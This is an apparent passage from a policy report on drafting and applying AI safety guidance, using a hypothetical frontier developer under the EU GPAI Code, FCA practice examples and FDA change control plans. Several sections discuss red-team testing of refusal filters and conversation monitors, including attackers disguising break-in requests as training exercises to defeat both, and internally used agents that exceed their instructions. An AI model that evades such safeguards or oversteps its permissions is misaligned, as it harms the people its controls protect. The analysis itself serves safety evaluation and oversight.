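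Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists five topics that the expectations cover: transparency, the lawful basis for using personal data, people's rights over their data, whether a model itself contains personal data, and special category data. Special category data is information about sensitive matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, which the law generally forbids companies to process unless one of a list of conditions applies. Jameson calls special category data "a known problem without a solution". Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, some of which inevitably reveals that somebody is ill, and none of the conditions fits this neatly.

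In draft guidelines on web scraping, the European Data Protection Board suggests that incidental collection of sensitive data may fall outside the strict prohibition, case by case, if four conditions are met. The processing must resemble what a search engine does, the collection must be unintentional, it must have been difficult to know beforehand whether the material would include sensitive data, and the developer must take measures to prevent the data from spreading. The comparison with search engines comes from a court case about them and fits AI models poorly, because a search engine directs users to a page, whereas a model is trained on its contents.

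The episode shows a general limit of guidance. When a statute doesn't fit a technology, officials can describe the problem, suggest a generous reading and promise to be reasonable, but they cannot amend it. On AI agents, the Information Commission sensibly asked for evidence before saying much, although one of its officials, Richard Nevinson, told developers that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

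### Good and poor practice: the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The FCA relies instead on existing requirements, especially the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business.

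Firms liked this policy but found it hard to tell what the existing requirements meant for new and untested uses of AI, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in an article republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the FCA that some of its members saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems, with evidence that they existed.

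On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice covering the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its services going when something breaks. One concern was overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A bank that uses one company's model for customer service, fraud checks and lending may assess the risks of each use separately but have no plan for when the model is unavailable.

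The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the examples came from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and the schemes in which firms test AI under its oversight. They are more credible than invented scenarios because a firm did each of these things. This also answers part of the objection from TheCityUK's more sceptical members.

An example of poor practice is also, in effect, a warning to any firm that recognises itself in it. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expected it to act through supervision and enforcement. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

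An example of good or poor practice doesn't always show which detail made the difference. If a good firm had a person review every tenth decision by an AI system, readers can't tell whether every twentieth would have been enough. Cautious firms will copy the example exactly, so it will work much like the prescriptive rules the FCA said it did not want.

### How much detail to give

Behind all these styles lies a choice between principles, which state an aim, and specifications, which state exactly what to do. "Test adequately before release" is neither. It has the vagueness of a principle without naming an aim. Imagine a bank that wants to release a chatbot to answer questions about loans. A regulator could improve the instruction in three ways, the first of which is to write a proper principle:

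> Before release, have good grounds to believe that the chatbot will not mislead customers about the cost of a loan, and be able to explain those grounds.

The bank is free to choose the cheapest convincing method, switch to a better one next year, and do less if the chatbot only handles a few simple questions. But it does not find out whether its grounds were good enough until the regulator looks at them, quite possibly after something has gone wrong. A careless competitor can also do half the work and claim to have met the same principle.

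A regulator could instead describe a procedure:

> List the ways the chatbot could mislead customers about costs, and set a pass mark for each. Test the version you will release, on questions its builders have not seen. Have someone outside the product team review the results. Record who approved the release and why.

The bank now has a plan that it can budget for and an auditor can follow, but it gives up some time and some control over how it organises its work. It still chooses its own pass marks, so it can set them too low, follow every step and release a bad chatbot, although the record will show who chose them.

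The most detailed version is a specification:

> In the 30 days before release, ask the final version 300 questions drawn at random from real customer enquiries about loan costs. Release it only if no answer misstates a cost. Repeat the test whenever the model changes. Keep the answers for five years.

The bank now knows exactly what to do and can easily prove that it did it. But it must repeat the test whenever its supplier updates the model, at the same cost for a small bank as for a large one. It must also delay the release over a single trivial error, and it gets no credit for using a better method.

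A regulator that writes "300" is also choosing a tolerable error rate on behalf of every bank and its customers, and it ought to explain that choice. A chatbot that misstated costs in 1% of its answers would pass with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, so passing is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a chatbot that is wrong once in 200 answers would pass 22% of the time, and with 10,000 questions a day it would mislead about 50 customers daily.

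The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and vague standards take more work to apply, so precision is worthwhile when many people often face the same situation. By that reasoning, a regulator could sensibly specify tests for customer-service chatbots, which thousands of firms use in similar ways. Specifying tests for frontier models would be unwise because there are few developers, each new model can bring new risks, and the tests change every few months, so a procedure is probably the best that officials can offer.

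They can also combine the levels, as Measure 8.1 does. It sets a general duty and describes a detailed arrangement that a company may follow if it wants certainty. This seems the most promising design for AI guidance, provided that officials accept alternatives in practice. Parrillo found that American agencies rarely do.

### A checklist for judging a document

These questions apply to any guidance on AI safety, whether one is drafting it, commenting on it or deciding whether to follow it.

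1. Can a reader tell from the first page whether the document binds anyone, and does "must" appear only where a law already requires something?
2. Does each group of readers know which parts are meant for it?
3. If two colleagues separately apply the definitions to a real event, do they reach the same answer?
4. Can a company tell whether its system is covered, and could it escape by rewording its advertising?
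5. Can a manager assign each practice to a named person and check later whether that person did it?
6. Which practices come first for a company that can't do all of them at once?
7. What records should the company keep, for how long, and who will use them?
8. Do the examples include a hard case, and one that falls just outside the scope?
9. Do references to standards give the edition, and is someone responsible for updating them?
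10. Who receives an incident report, how soon, and may they use it against the company that sent it?
11. Do the authors list what they left out and say who will deal with it?
12. What must a company show if it wants to use a different method?

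## How a developer uses guidance before and after release

Wexcombe, a hypothetical company, is about to release a general-purpose model. It employs 400 people, has annual revenue of about $900 million, sells in Europe and California, and has signed the GPAI Code. It will offer the model as a chat assistant and to businesses, including a freight company that wants an AI agent to rebook delayed shipments. Most of Wexcombe's instructions come from the Code, and AISI and an industry body have published some of the testing methods the company needs.

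### Scope, risks and a threshold

Wexcombe first has to work out which guidance applies to it. According to the European Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, so Wexcombe only has to determine whether the Safety and Security chapter applies too. It used 2 × 10^26 operations in training, which is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's, so there is little doubt that it does. A company only just above the EU's threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept that. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

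The work starts long before release. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and Wexcombe already knew this about its model when it planned the training run. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) then gives the company four weeks to confirm its safety framework, and no later than two weeks before release.

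Next, Wexcombe identifies risks. The Code requires it to consider four, and to look for others in the literature, incident databases, forecasts and what it knows of similar models. It then writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. Wexcombe's risk staff add a scenario for a risk the Code doesn't list, in which many customers' agents make the same mistake on the same day. They can do this because they know what Wexcombe's customers are building, which the Code's drafters could not have known.

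The company must also set a threshold for action before it sees any results. Under the Code, it defines tiers of risk, sets out the protections for each tier, and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. For cyberattacks, Wexcombe's executives propose that the model crosses the threshold if it can guide someone without security training through a complete break-in to a small company's network. In that case, they will release it only with safeguards that let through fewer than 100 dangerous answers a month. The board's risk committee approves both the threshold and the safeguard requirement. No official chose the limit of 100, but the AI Office may ask Wexcombe to justify it.

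### Evaluation and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, describes three kinds of test in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a particular skill that attackers usually lack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of an attack in a safe setting, some with the model and some without it.

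Wexcombe's model scores well above its predecessor, so the relative assessment can't clear it. The company moves on to the other two assessments, and the simulation shows that novices with the model can break into a mock network. Adding tests in this way takes time. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including the report, another one to two weeks for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough tests. A developer that has allowed only ten days for testing won't have time for the most thorough ones.

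The model has crossed the threshold, so Wexcombe needs safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with break-ins and adds a filter that checks each answer. Its testers then make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help, and all fail.

If all 3,000 attempts fail, we can estimate an upper bound on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% a 95% upper bound. When n attempts all fail and n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n.

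Suppose users make a million similar attempts a month. The 0.1% bound allows for up to 1,000 dangerous answers. The real number may be far lower, possibly zero, but the test does not rule out 1,000, and Wexcombe's own limit is 100.

| Independent attempts, all blocked | 95% upper bound per attempt | Failures not ruled out in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
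| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The most direct way for regulators to address this shortfall in guidance is to ask for enough tests to support the company's own limit, which here means slightly more than 30,000 attempts with no successes. That is affordable if software generates the attempts, but too expensive if experts write each one. The result is also sensitive to a single success, which in the original 3,000 attempts would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

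Guidance could also ask for a second safeguard. Say that Wexcombe builds a monitor that reads whole conversations and stops suspicious ones. With the filter switched off, the monitor blocks all 300 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. If the two safeguards fail independently, the combined bound is 0.1% × 1%, or 10 failures in a million attempts. Confidence drops to about 90%, since either bound could be wrong. But independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker who disguises a break-in as a training exercise may well fool both safeguards with the same story, and then the second adds little. The guidance should therefore ask developers to test the two together, using attempts designed to beat both.

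A staged release limits the number of attempts instead. If Wexcombe begins with a few thousand customers whose identities it has checked, and they make 50,000 attempts a month, the same 0.1% bound allows for up to 50 failures a month, which is within the limit. The company also sees how real people try to misuse the model, which matters because the calculation depends on test attempts resembling real ones.

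Testers' attempts often differ from real ones. Suppose 1% of real attempts use a trick that no tester thought of, and it works half the time. Wexcombe would then have 5,000 failures a month, five times its supposed upper bound, with no sign of the problem in its test results. The testers' attempts may also be too similar to each other. If they wrote 100 variations on each of 30 ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, they have effectively run about 30 tests, and the bound is close to 10%. After release, attackers tell each other what works, so the mix of attempts shifts towards the successful ones. UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because they do not mirror real use.

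### Outside review and the release decision

The Code calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched and found nobody suitable. Wexcombe chooses the evaluators and decides how long they get and whether they may test with the safeguards off. It gives two firms three weeks. One finds a disguise that gets past both safeguards in 4 of 200 attempts, and Wexcombe fixes the weakness. This finding is probably the most useful result of the process, but it doesn't certify the model as safe, which UK AISI thought outside testers could not yet do.

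The executives now have to decide on the release. No American or European authority has to approve it, but Wexcombe must meet its own criteria. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company must also send the AI Office its Model Report before the model goes on the market. The head of research, who owns the risk, wants a full release. The chief risk officer argues that 3,000 attempts are too few to show that the model would stay within a limit of 100 failures a month, and that the fix has been tested for only a few days. The board committee sides with the risk officer and approves a staged release for two months.

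The committee could instead have raised the limit to 1,000. But under the Code, a company is expected to justify its criteria, and it would struggle to do so honestly if it had changed them the week before launch. Guidance helps here mainly by making the company commit to its criteria before it knows the result.

### Documentation, monitoring and incidents

Wexcombe gives the AI Office the full Model Report, business customers technical information about the model, and the public a summary. California also requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much it used outside evaluators. The company can leave out security details and trade secrets, which gives it considerable discretion. It should at least publish the number of attempts in its safeguard test beside the result, because "no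 successful attacks" is much weaker evidence after 30 attempts than after 30,000.

The Code calls for continuous monitoring after release, plus lighter tests at trigger points that the company defines in its framework. UK AISI suggested retesting after a significant change to the system, such as adding web search or letting customers fine-tune the model, and when outsiders invent something that makes an unchanged model more capable. Wexcombe's security team decides what to watch, within limits set by privacy law and customer contracts. Some customers have paid for zero data retention, so the company will see little of what happens in their accounts.

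In the sixth week, a water company in Spain loses control of its pumps for a day. The attackers' code looks as if the model wrote it. The Code requires a first report within two days if a model has caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or if the developer reasonably suspects that it has. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Wexcombe's lawyers would prefer to wait for proof. But "reasonably suspected" is a low standard, and under the European Commission's text, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The head of incident response sends a short report on the second day and a fuller one later.

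Incident reports miss some kinds of failure, so someone has to look for them. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, points out that the US database of adverse events cannot capture a model that gradually gets worse, because a gradual decline is not a reportable event.

### Who checks the work inside the company

At several points in this story, Wexcombe's managers assessed their own work. Companies usually address this problem through internal audit, because the auditors report to the board and not to the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, considered how this could work at a frontier developer, partly to inform guidance on the Code's eighth commitment. They found little evidence that the checks developers already buy, such as model evaluations and security certificates, cover how the whole company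 manages risk.

They distinguish three levels of audit, which differ a good deal in cost and in how long the results stay valid.

| Level | What an auditor might ask at Wexcombe | Cost and disruption | How fast the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Were the 3,000 attempts really independent? | High | Quickly, as models and attacks change |
| System | Do the logs record what the monitor blocked? | Medium | More slowly |
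| Governance | Did the board committee see the upper bound, or only the words "no failures"? | Low | Slowest |

Gomez and colleagues don't recommend the same level or supplier for every company. An in-house team keeps secrets more easily but may find it harder to be independent, especially in a company dominated by its founders. An outside firm is more credible but creates more security risk. They see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive on staff who brings in specialists as needed. That would suit Wexcombe, which can't keep a team of model experts busy all year.

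Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures the paper cites, so an annual audit could report on a model that the company has already replaced three times. But more frequent audits take time from the safety staff who are testing the next release. Wexcombe could reasonably audit its governance once a year, its logging and access controls every quarter, and one important claim about the model before each major release.

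Auditors also need to interview staff and see records, because an organisation chart shows who is supposed to be able to stop a release but not whether anyone has ever done it. For the most sensitive material, such as model code, the paper suggests tiered permissions, time limits, or a secure room where auditors can read files without copying them. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on auditing standards and published research rather than a trial audit at a developer, so the paper does not show how many bad releases an audit would prevent.

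### A regulated case: agreeing updates in advance

Wexcombe will want to update its model within months, and a material change may send it through the full assessment again. Makers of medical devices have had this problem for longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally needs a new submission. This works well enough for a metal hip, but it is inconvenient for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it on more data.

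The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. When it first applies to sell a device, the maker describes the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those updates without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, Congress put it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and applies to all three main routes to the American market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission.

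A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, and says whether they will be the same on every device and whether software will make them automatically.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, and introduce the update.
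- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The details and examples that follow come from the December 2024 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Its first page says that the guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and that a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a maker's own plan, departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize such devices or go to court to stop their sale. California law likewise holds companies to the safety frameworks they write.

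One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a set margin of the original device's. In the first scenario, the retrained version passes, so the maker updates the labelling, tells users and keeps a record, but doesn't need to make a new submission.

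In the second scenario, the retrained software can now predict instability before it begins, which could save lives. But the plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker must submit a new application before it can advertise the ability. In a stricter example, a maker of ventilator software carries out a planned update but has to measure success against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It must also submit a new application. The FDA gives up some flexibility so that it knows exactly what it agreed to.

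The comparison with the original device is worth copying. If each update only had to perform within a margin of the previous one, small losses could add up over ten updates to a much worse device.

### A real update, and how many makers use plans

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, had a change plan authorised along with the original device. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of them from the company, describe an update made under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The update added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as inputs alongside the scan. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version found 34 of the 83 and the new one found 37. The new version was also slightly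 better at ruling out the disease in patients who had other lung diseases. It easily met the plan's requirement that it be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure.

The differences are too small to show that the update is better, as the authors acknowledge. Passing the test also gives patients less assurance than it might seem to. The test reused the 300 patients from the original study, 85.7% of whom were White. Among those whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. A change plan can ensure that an update performs about as well as the original on the agreed test, but anything the test left out remains unchecked in the update. A maker that tests update after update on the same patients may also gradually fit its software to them.

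Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they leave 15 plans for 2023 and 2025, while *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 in 2025 in radiology alone. That review suggests a reason, since the FDA's public database and the summary for the individual device did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

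Plans are therefore uncommon but apparently spreading, at least in radiology. Dabek's team called the low uptake a missed opportunity and did not identify its cause. Some makers may have no updates in mind, and others may find it easier to file a new submission than to predict what they will want to change. The published information also has a serious gap, because no public summary in the radiology review described continuous monitoring of performance or the decline that would trigger retraining. Hospitals therefore can't tell from the summaries what would lead a maker to change its scanner software.

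Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the international forum of device regulators has also issued guidance on these plans for software. The EU's AI Act exempts changes to high-risk systems from a fresh assessment if the provider defined them in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

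Such a plan would work for Wexcombe's routine changes. The company could agree with the AI Office that retraining on newer text needs only a short set of tests, while new tools or longer unsupervised tasks need the full assessment. But a plan only covers changes that someone foresaw, and surprises like the patient monitor's new ability are normal in a general-purpose model. The FDA has not solved this either. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking the public how it should evaluate devices based on generative AI before release and monitor them afterwards.

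### What passes from developer to deployer

Wexcombe has tested a model, but the freight company will run an agent with a budget, a list of contacts and access to booking software. The Code's safety chapter covers models, not the systems that customers build with them. It does expect developers to consider foreseeable uses, but the freight company has to assess whatever the developer's work doesn't cover.

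To do that, it needs information. The AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lists this as the first commitment in the Code's transparency chapter, which provides a standard form for the purpose. A form can't cover everything, and a sensible division of work would look roughly like this:

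| Task | Wexcombe, the developer | The freight company, the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for the job | States what the model can do, where it fails and which uses it has tested | Checks that rebooking shipments is among them |
| Testing | Tests for dangerous abilities and attacks on the safeguards | Tests the finished agent on its own routes, prices and software |
| Permissions | Supplies controls that limit what an agent can do | Decides how much the agent may spend and whom it may contact |
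| Oversight | Explains how to interrupt an agent | Names the person who approves large bookings and can stop it |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across all customers | Checks individual bookings and keeps the logs |
| Updates | Gives notice and keeps the old version available for a while | Repeats its tests before switching |
| Incidents | Reports to the authorities and warns other customers | Tells Wexcombe promptly and helps anyone affected |

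Logs and updates are the most likely to go wrong, because each company can assume that the other is handling them. If the freight company chose zero retention and keeps no logs itself, nobody can find out why the agent sent 40 containers to the wrong port. If Wexcombe replaces the model overnight, the freight company will be using a model it hasn't tested. A contract can settle both points in a paragraph. Small deployers have little power to negotiate with a developer, so guidance would help them most by specifying a minimum notice period for updates, which they could then ask for.

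### Where guidance fails in use

A conscientious company can follow every step and still test the wrong thing. Medicine has more experience with this problem than AI developers do. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined public summaries for 691 devices and found that fewer than half gave the size of the test sample and only 4.5% gave patient demographics. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covered 717 devices with documents and found that 5% had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of using old records. Only 8% had tests that included a human working with the software, although radiologists are supposed to use it that way. The makers may have done more than they published, but a hospital choosing a device has only the published information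 to rely on.

Wexcombe's testers have a similar weakness. They speak English, know how the filter works, and stop testing at six. A good remedy is to recruit some testers who have never met the team and, after each release, to replace part of the test set with attempts copied from real users.

Guidance can also lead people to fill in forms when they should be thinking. Wexcombe could have written in its Model Report that it made 3,000 attempts and observed no failures. That would have been true, and the report would have looked complete and reassured a hurried reader, even if nobody had asked whether 3,000 attempts were enough to show that failures would stay within the limit of 100 a month. Guidance would do better to require the person who approved the release to write a one-page argument stating the main claim, the evidence for it, and what result would have changed the decision.

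The hardest failure to fix is that most of the assessment came after the company had started using the model internally. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and Wexcombe did most of its work in the weeks before that date. By then, its engineers had been using the model for two months to write the company's own software, with access to its servers and without the filter. An agent that exceeded its instructions in that period could have done serious damage before the release process had properly begun. Gomez and colleagues note that outside checks largely miss the internal use of models before release.

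The existing documents give Wexcombe some guidance on internal use. The Code requires a company's framework to take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and lets the company choose its own trigger points for lighter tests. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Wexcombe could therefore make the first day of internal access a trigger point, run the break-in simulation before then, and give the early model only the permissions it would give a new contractor. It would apply the same threshold and tests two months earlier than for a public release, and the same person could say no.

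## Publishing guidance in time and revising it

Wexcombe had the GPAI Code before it trained its model. Many companies have to start without such a document because officials can't easily tell when they know enough to write one.

Officials who publish guidance early have little evidence to go on. The UK government's 2023 list of safety processes had no heading for agents that overstep their instructions, at a time when few agents could do so in a serious way. But if officials wait, companies have to guess what they will recommend. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications must still decide which of the software's decisions to log and how to test it for bias. If officials recommend different records two years later, the firm has to rebuild its product or, more probably, argue that its own method is good enough. Its competitors will be arguing the same for their own methods, and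 officials will find it hard to tell all of them that they chose wrongly.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems show what happens when guidance is late. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, a year later. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

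Companies also needed technical standards to know how to meet the duties. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research service. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Both bodies work by consensus among experts from many countries, which is slow. In October 2025 they agreed on shortcuts, such as skipping the final vote on a standard that had done well in an earlier vote.

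The Commission began work on the guidelines in reasonable time. Its consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would amend the AI Act and postpone the high-risk duties. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, told a parliamentary committee on 26 January that the Omnibus would allow "a bit more time" for guidelines and standards. The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines a week later.

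It published a draft on 19 May 2026, 106 days late and 75 days before companies' first duties were originally due to begin. It then extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. Under the original timetable, the duties would have begun ten days after the consultation closed, before companies had a final text.

By then the timetable had changed. The law firm Osborne Clarke dates the political agreement on the Omnibus to 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the delays as sixteen and twelve months respectively.

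The Commission has apparently not adopted final guidelines yet, since Uuk's newsletter of 24 November on the Act mentions no final version. It planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. If it does, companies will have the guidelines for eleven months before the first duties begin, compared with six under the original Act.

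### What the late guidelines caused

The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines, but it had proposed the postponement of the law more than two months before they were due, so the missed deadline cannot have prompted the proposal. Delays to the standards are a better explanation, since CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines by then.

The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for moving the dates. Publishing the guidelines on time would have solved only part of this problem. Companies would have known whether they had a high-risk system, but not how to test or document one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leave testing and documentation to later guidelines.

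The missing guidelines probably helped the Omnibus pass quickly. Duball writes that the Commission's lag played a key role in speeding it up, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards. Some of these businesses would presumably have welcomed a pause anyway, but the Commission's lag gave them an argument that was hard to answer. The prospect of a postponement may also have slowed work on the guidelines, because officials who expect one have less reason to hurry.

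Much of the Omnibus did not depend on the guidelines. Besides the delay, it bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, reduces paperwork for smaller companies and weakens a duty to train staff about AI.

The postponement gives companies sixteen extra months to put stand-alone high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, a company that sells a single unit before the start date can go on selling the same model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, which gives its maker a reason to leave the design largely unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final date, 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

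The Commission had also issued other guidelines late or with little notice. It published its guidelines on prohibited practices two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, and those on general-purpose models about two weeks before the duties for those models began that August. It adopted the final transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026), 13 days before most of the transparency duties applied.

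The legislators have now set more deadlines. By 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties take effect, the Commission must publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the Commission is 106 days late again, the guidance will appear on 17 December, two weeks after companies need it. The Commission has started earlier on its template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which was open for comment in November 2026, a year before anyone has to use it.

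The standards remain the larger problem. CEN and CENELEC published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in how these bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request is reasonable, since a company that follows these standards can presume it complies with the law. But consulting more people usually takes longer, and the remaining standards are more than a year late.

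The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers companies to the GPAI Code, which may well have to serve in place of standards for years.

### Ways to keep a document current

Officials have several ways to revise guidance, and each shifts some of the cost to companies.

The most common approach is to publish a draft and invite comments. The main drawback, as with the EU's high-risk guidelines, is that companies have to make decisions based on a text that may change. Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups told the Commission the draft could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk category. A company whose scheduling assistant is high-risk under the draft may waste money if it starts building the required controls now,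 but if it waits and the final text is the same, it will have lost half a year. Large companies can afford to prepare for both outcomes.

Numbered versions make it clear which text people mean. NIST published version 1.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, 1.1 in 2018 and 2.0 in February 2024. Version 2.0 added a top-level function on governance and moved or dropped many of the coded items under the others. A company that had organised its policies by the old codes had to match those policies to the new codes, and its contracts with suppliers might still cite the old version. Ohio's law on data-breach lawsuits, which anticipated such revisions, gives a company that relies on a listed framework one year to conform to a new version before it loses its defence under the law. Other legislatures that refer to guidance should also allow time to conform, because otherwise an agency can make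 a company non-compliant as soon as it publishes a new edition.

A fixed review date lets companies plan ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that guidance will stay the same until then. When NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, it promised a formal review by 2028. AI was changing too quickly to wait five years. ChatGPT was only two months old at the time, and NIST had to cover generative AI in a separate profile in July 2024, so companies now read the two documents together. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, for reasons unrelated to the review.

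Expiry dates are rarer. In April 2020 the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that treats psychiatric conditions such as insomnia and depression, for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted. When the emergency ended in May 2023, the agency gave makers 180 days to apply for normal authorisation or stop distributing the product. An expiry date prevents people from following an obsolete document indefinitely, but a company may build a product that relies on a temporary permission. An expiry date also works only if somebody has to act to renew the document. The Omnibus gives the Commission some new powers for five years, but these renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

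Officials can also keep the main text stable and change a technical annex. The Omnibus added such an annex to the AI Act. It lists codes for types of AI system, and these codes determine what each outside assessor may certify. The Commission can add or withdraw codes as technology changes, but the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each change and can extend that by another three, which slows updates. A manufacturer may also find that its usual assessor isn't approved for a new code.

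Guidance needs no such procedure. The European Commission says in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the examples "may be updated over time". It could then leave the general principles alone, and companies would have to recheck only the examples closest to their products. Its October report on the GPAI Code's eighth commitment similarly adds detail without changing the Code. The drawback is that a company must find the supplement and work out how much authority it has.

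A stable text with a numbered annex seems best for technical guidance on frontier models, because tests change much faster than their aims. Each new annex should state what changed and how long companies have to adapt.

### Whether guidance changes faster than law

People who prefer guidance to legislation often argue that officials can change guidance more quickly. The table tests this claim on four subjects, with time counted from the first public step in each.

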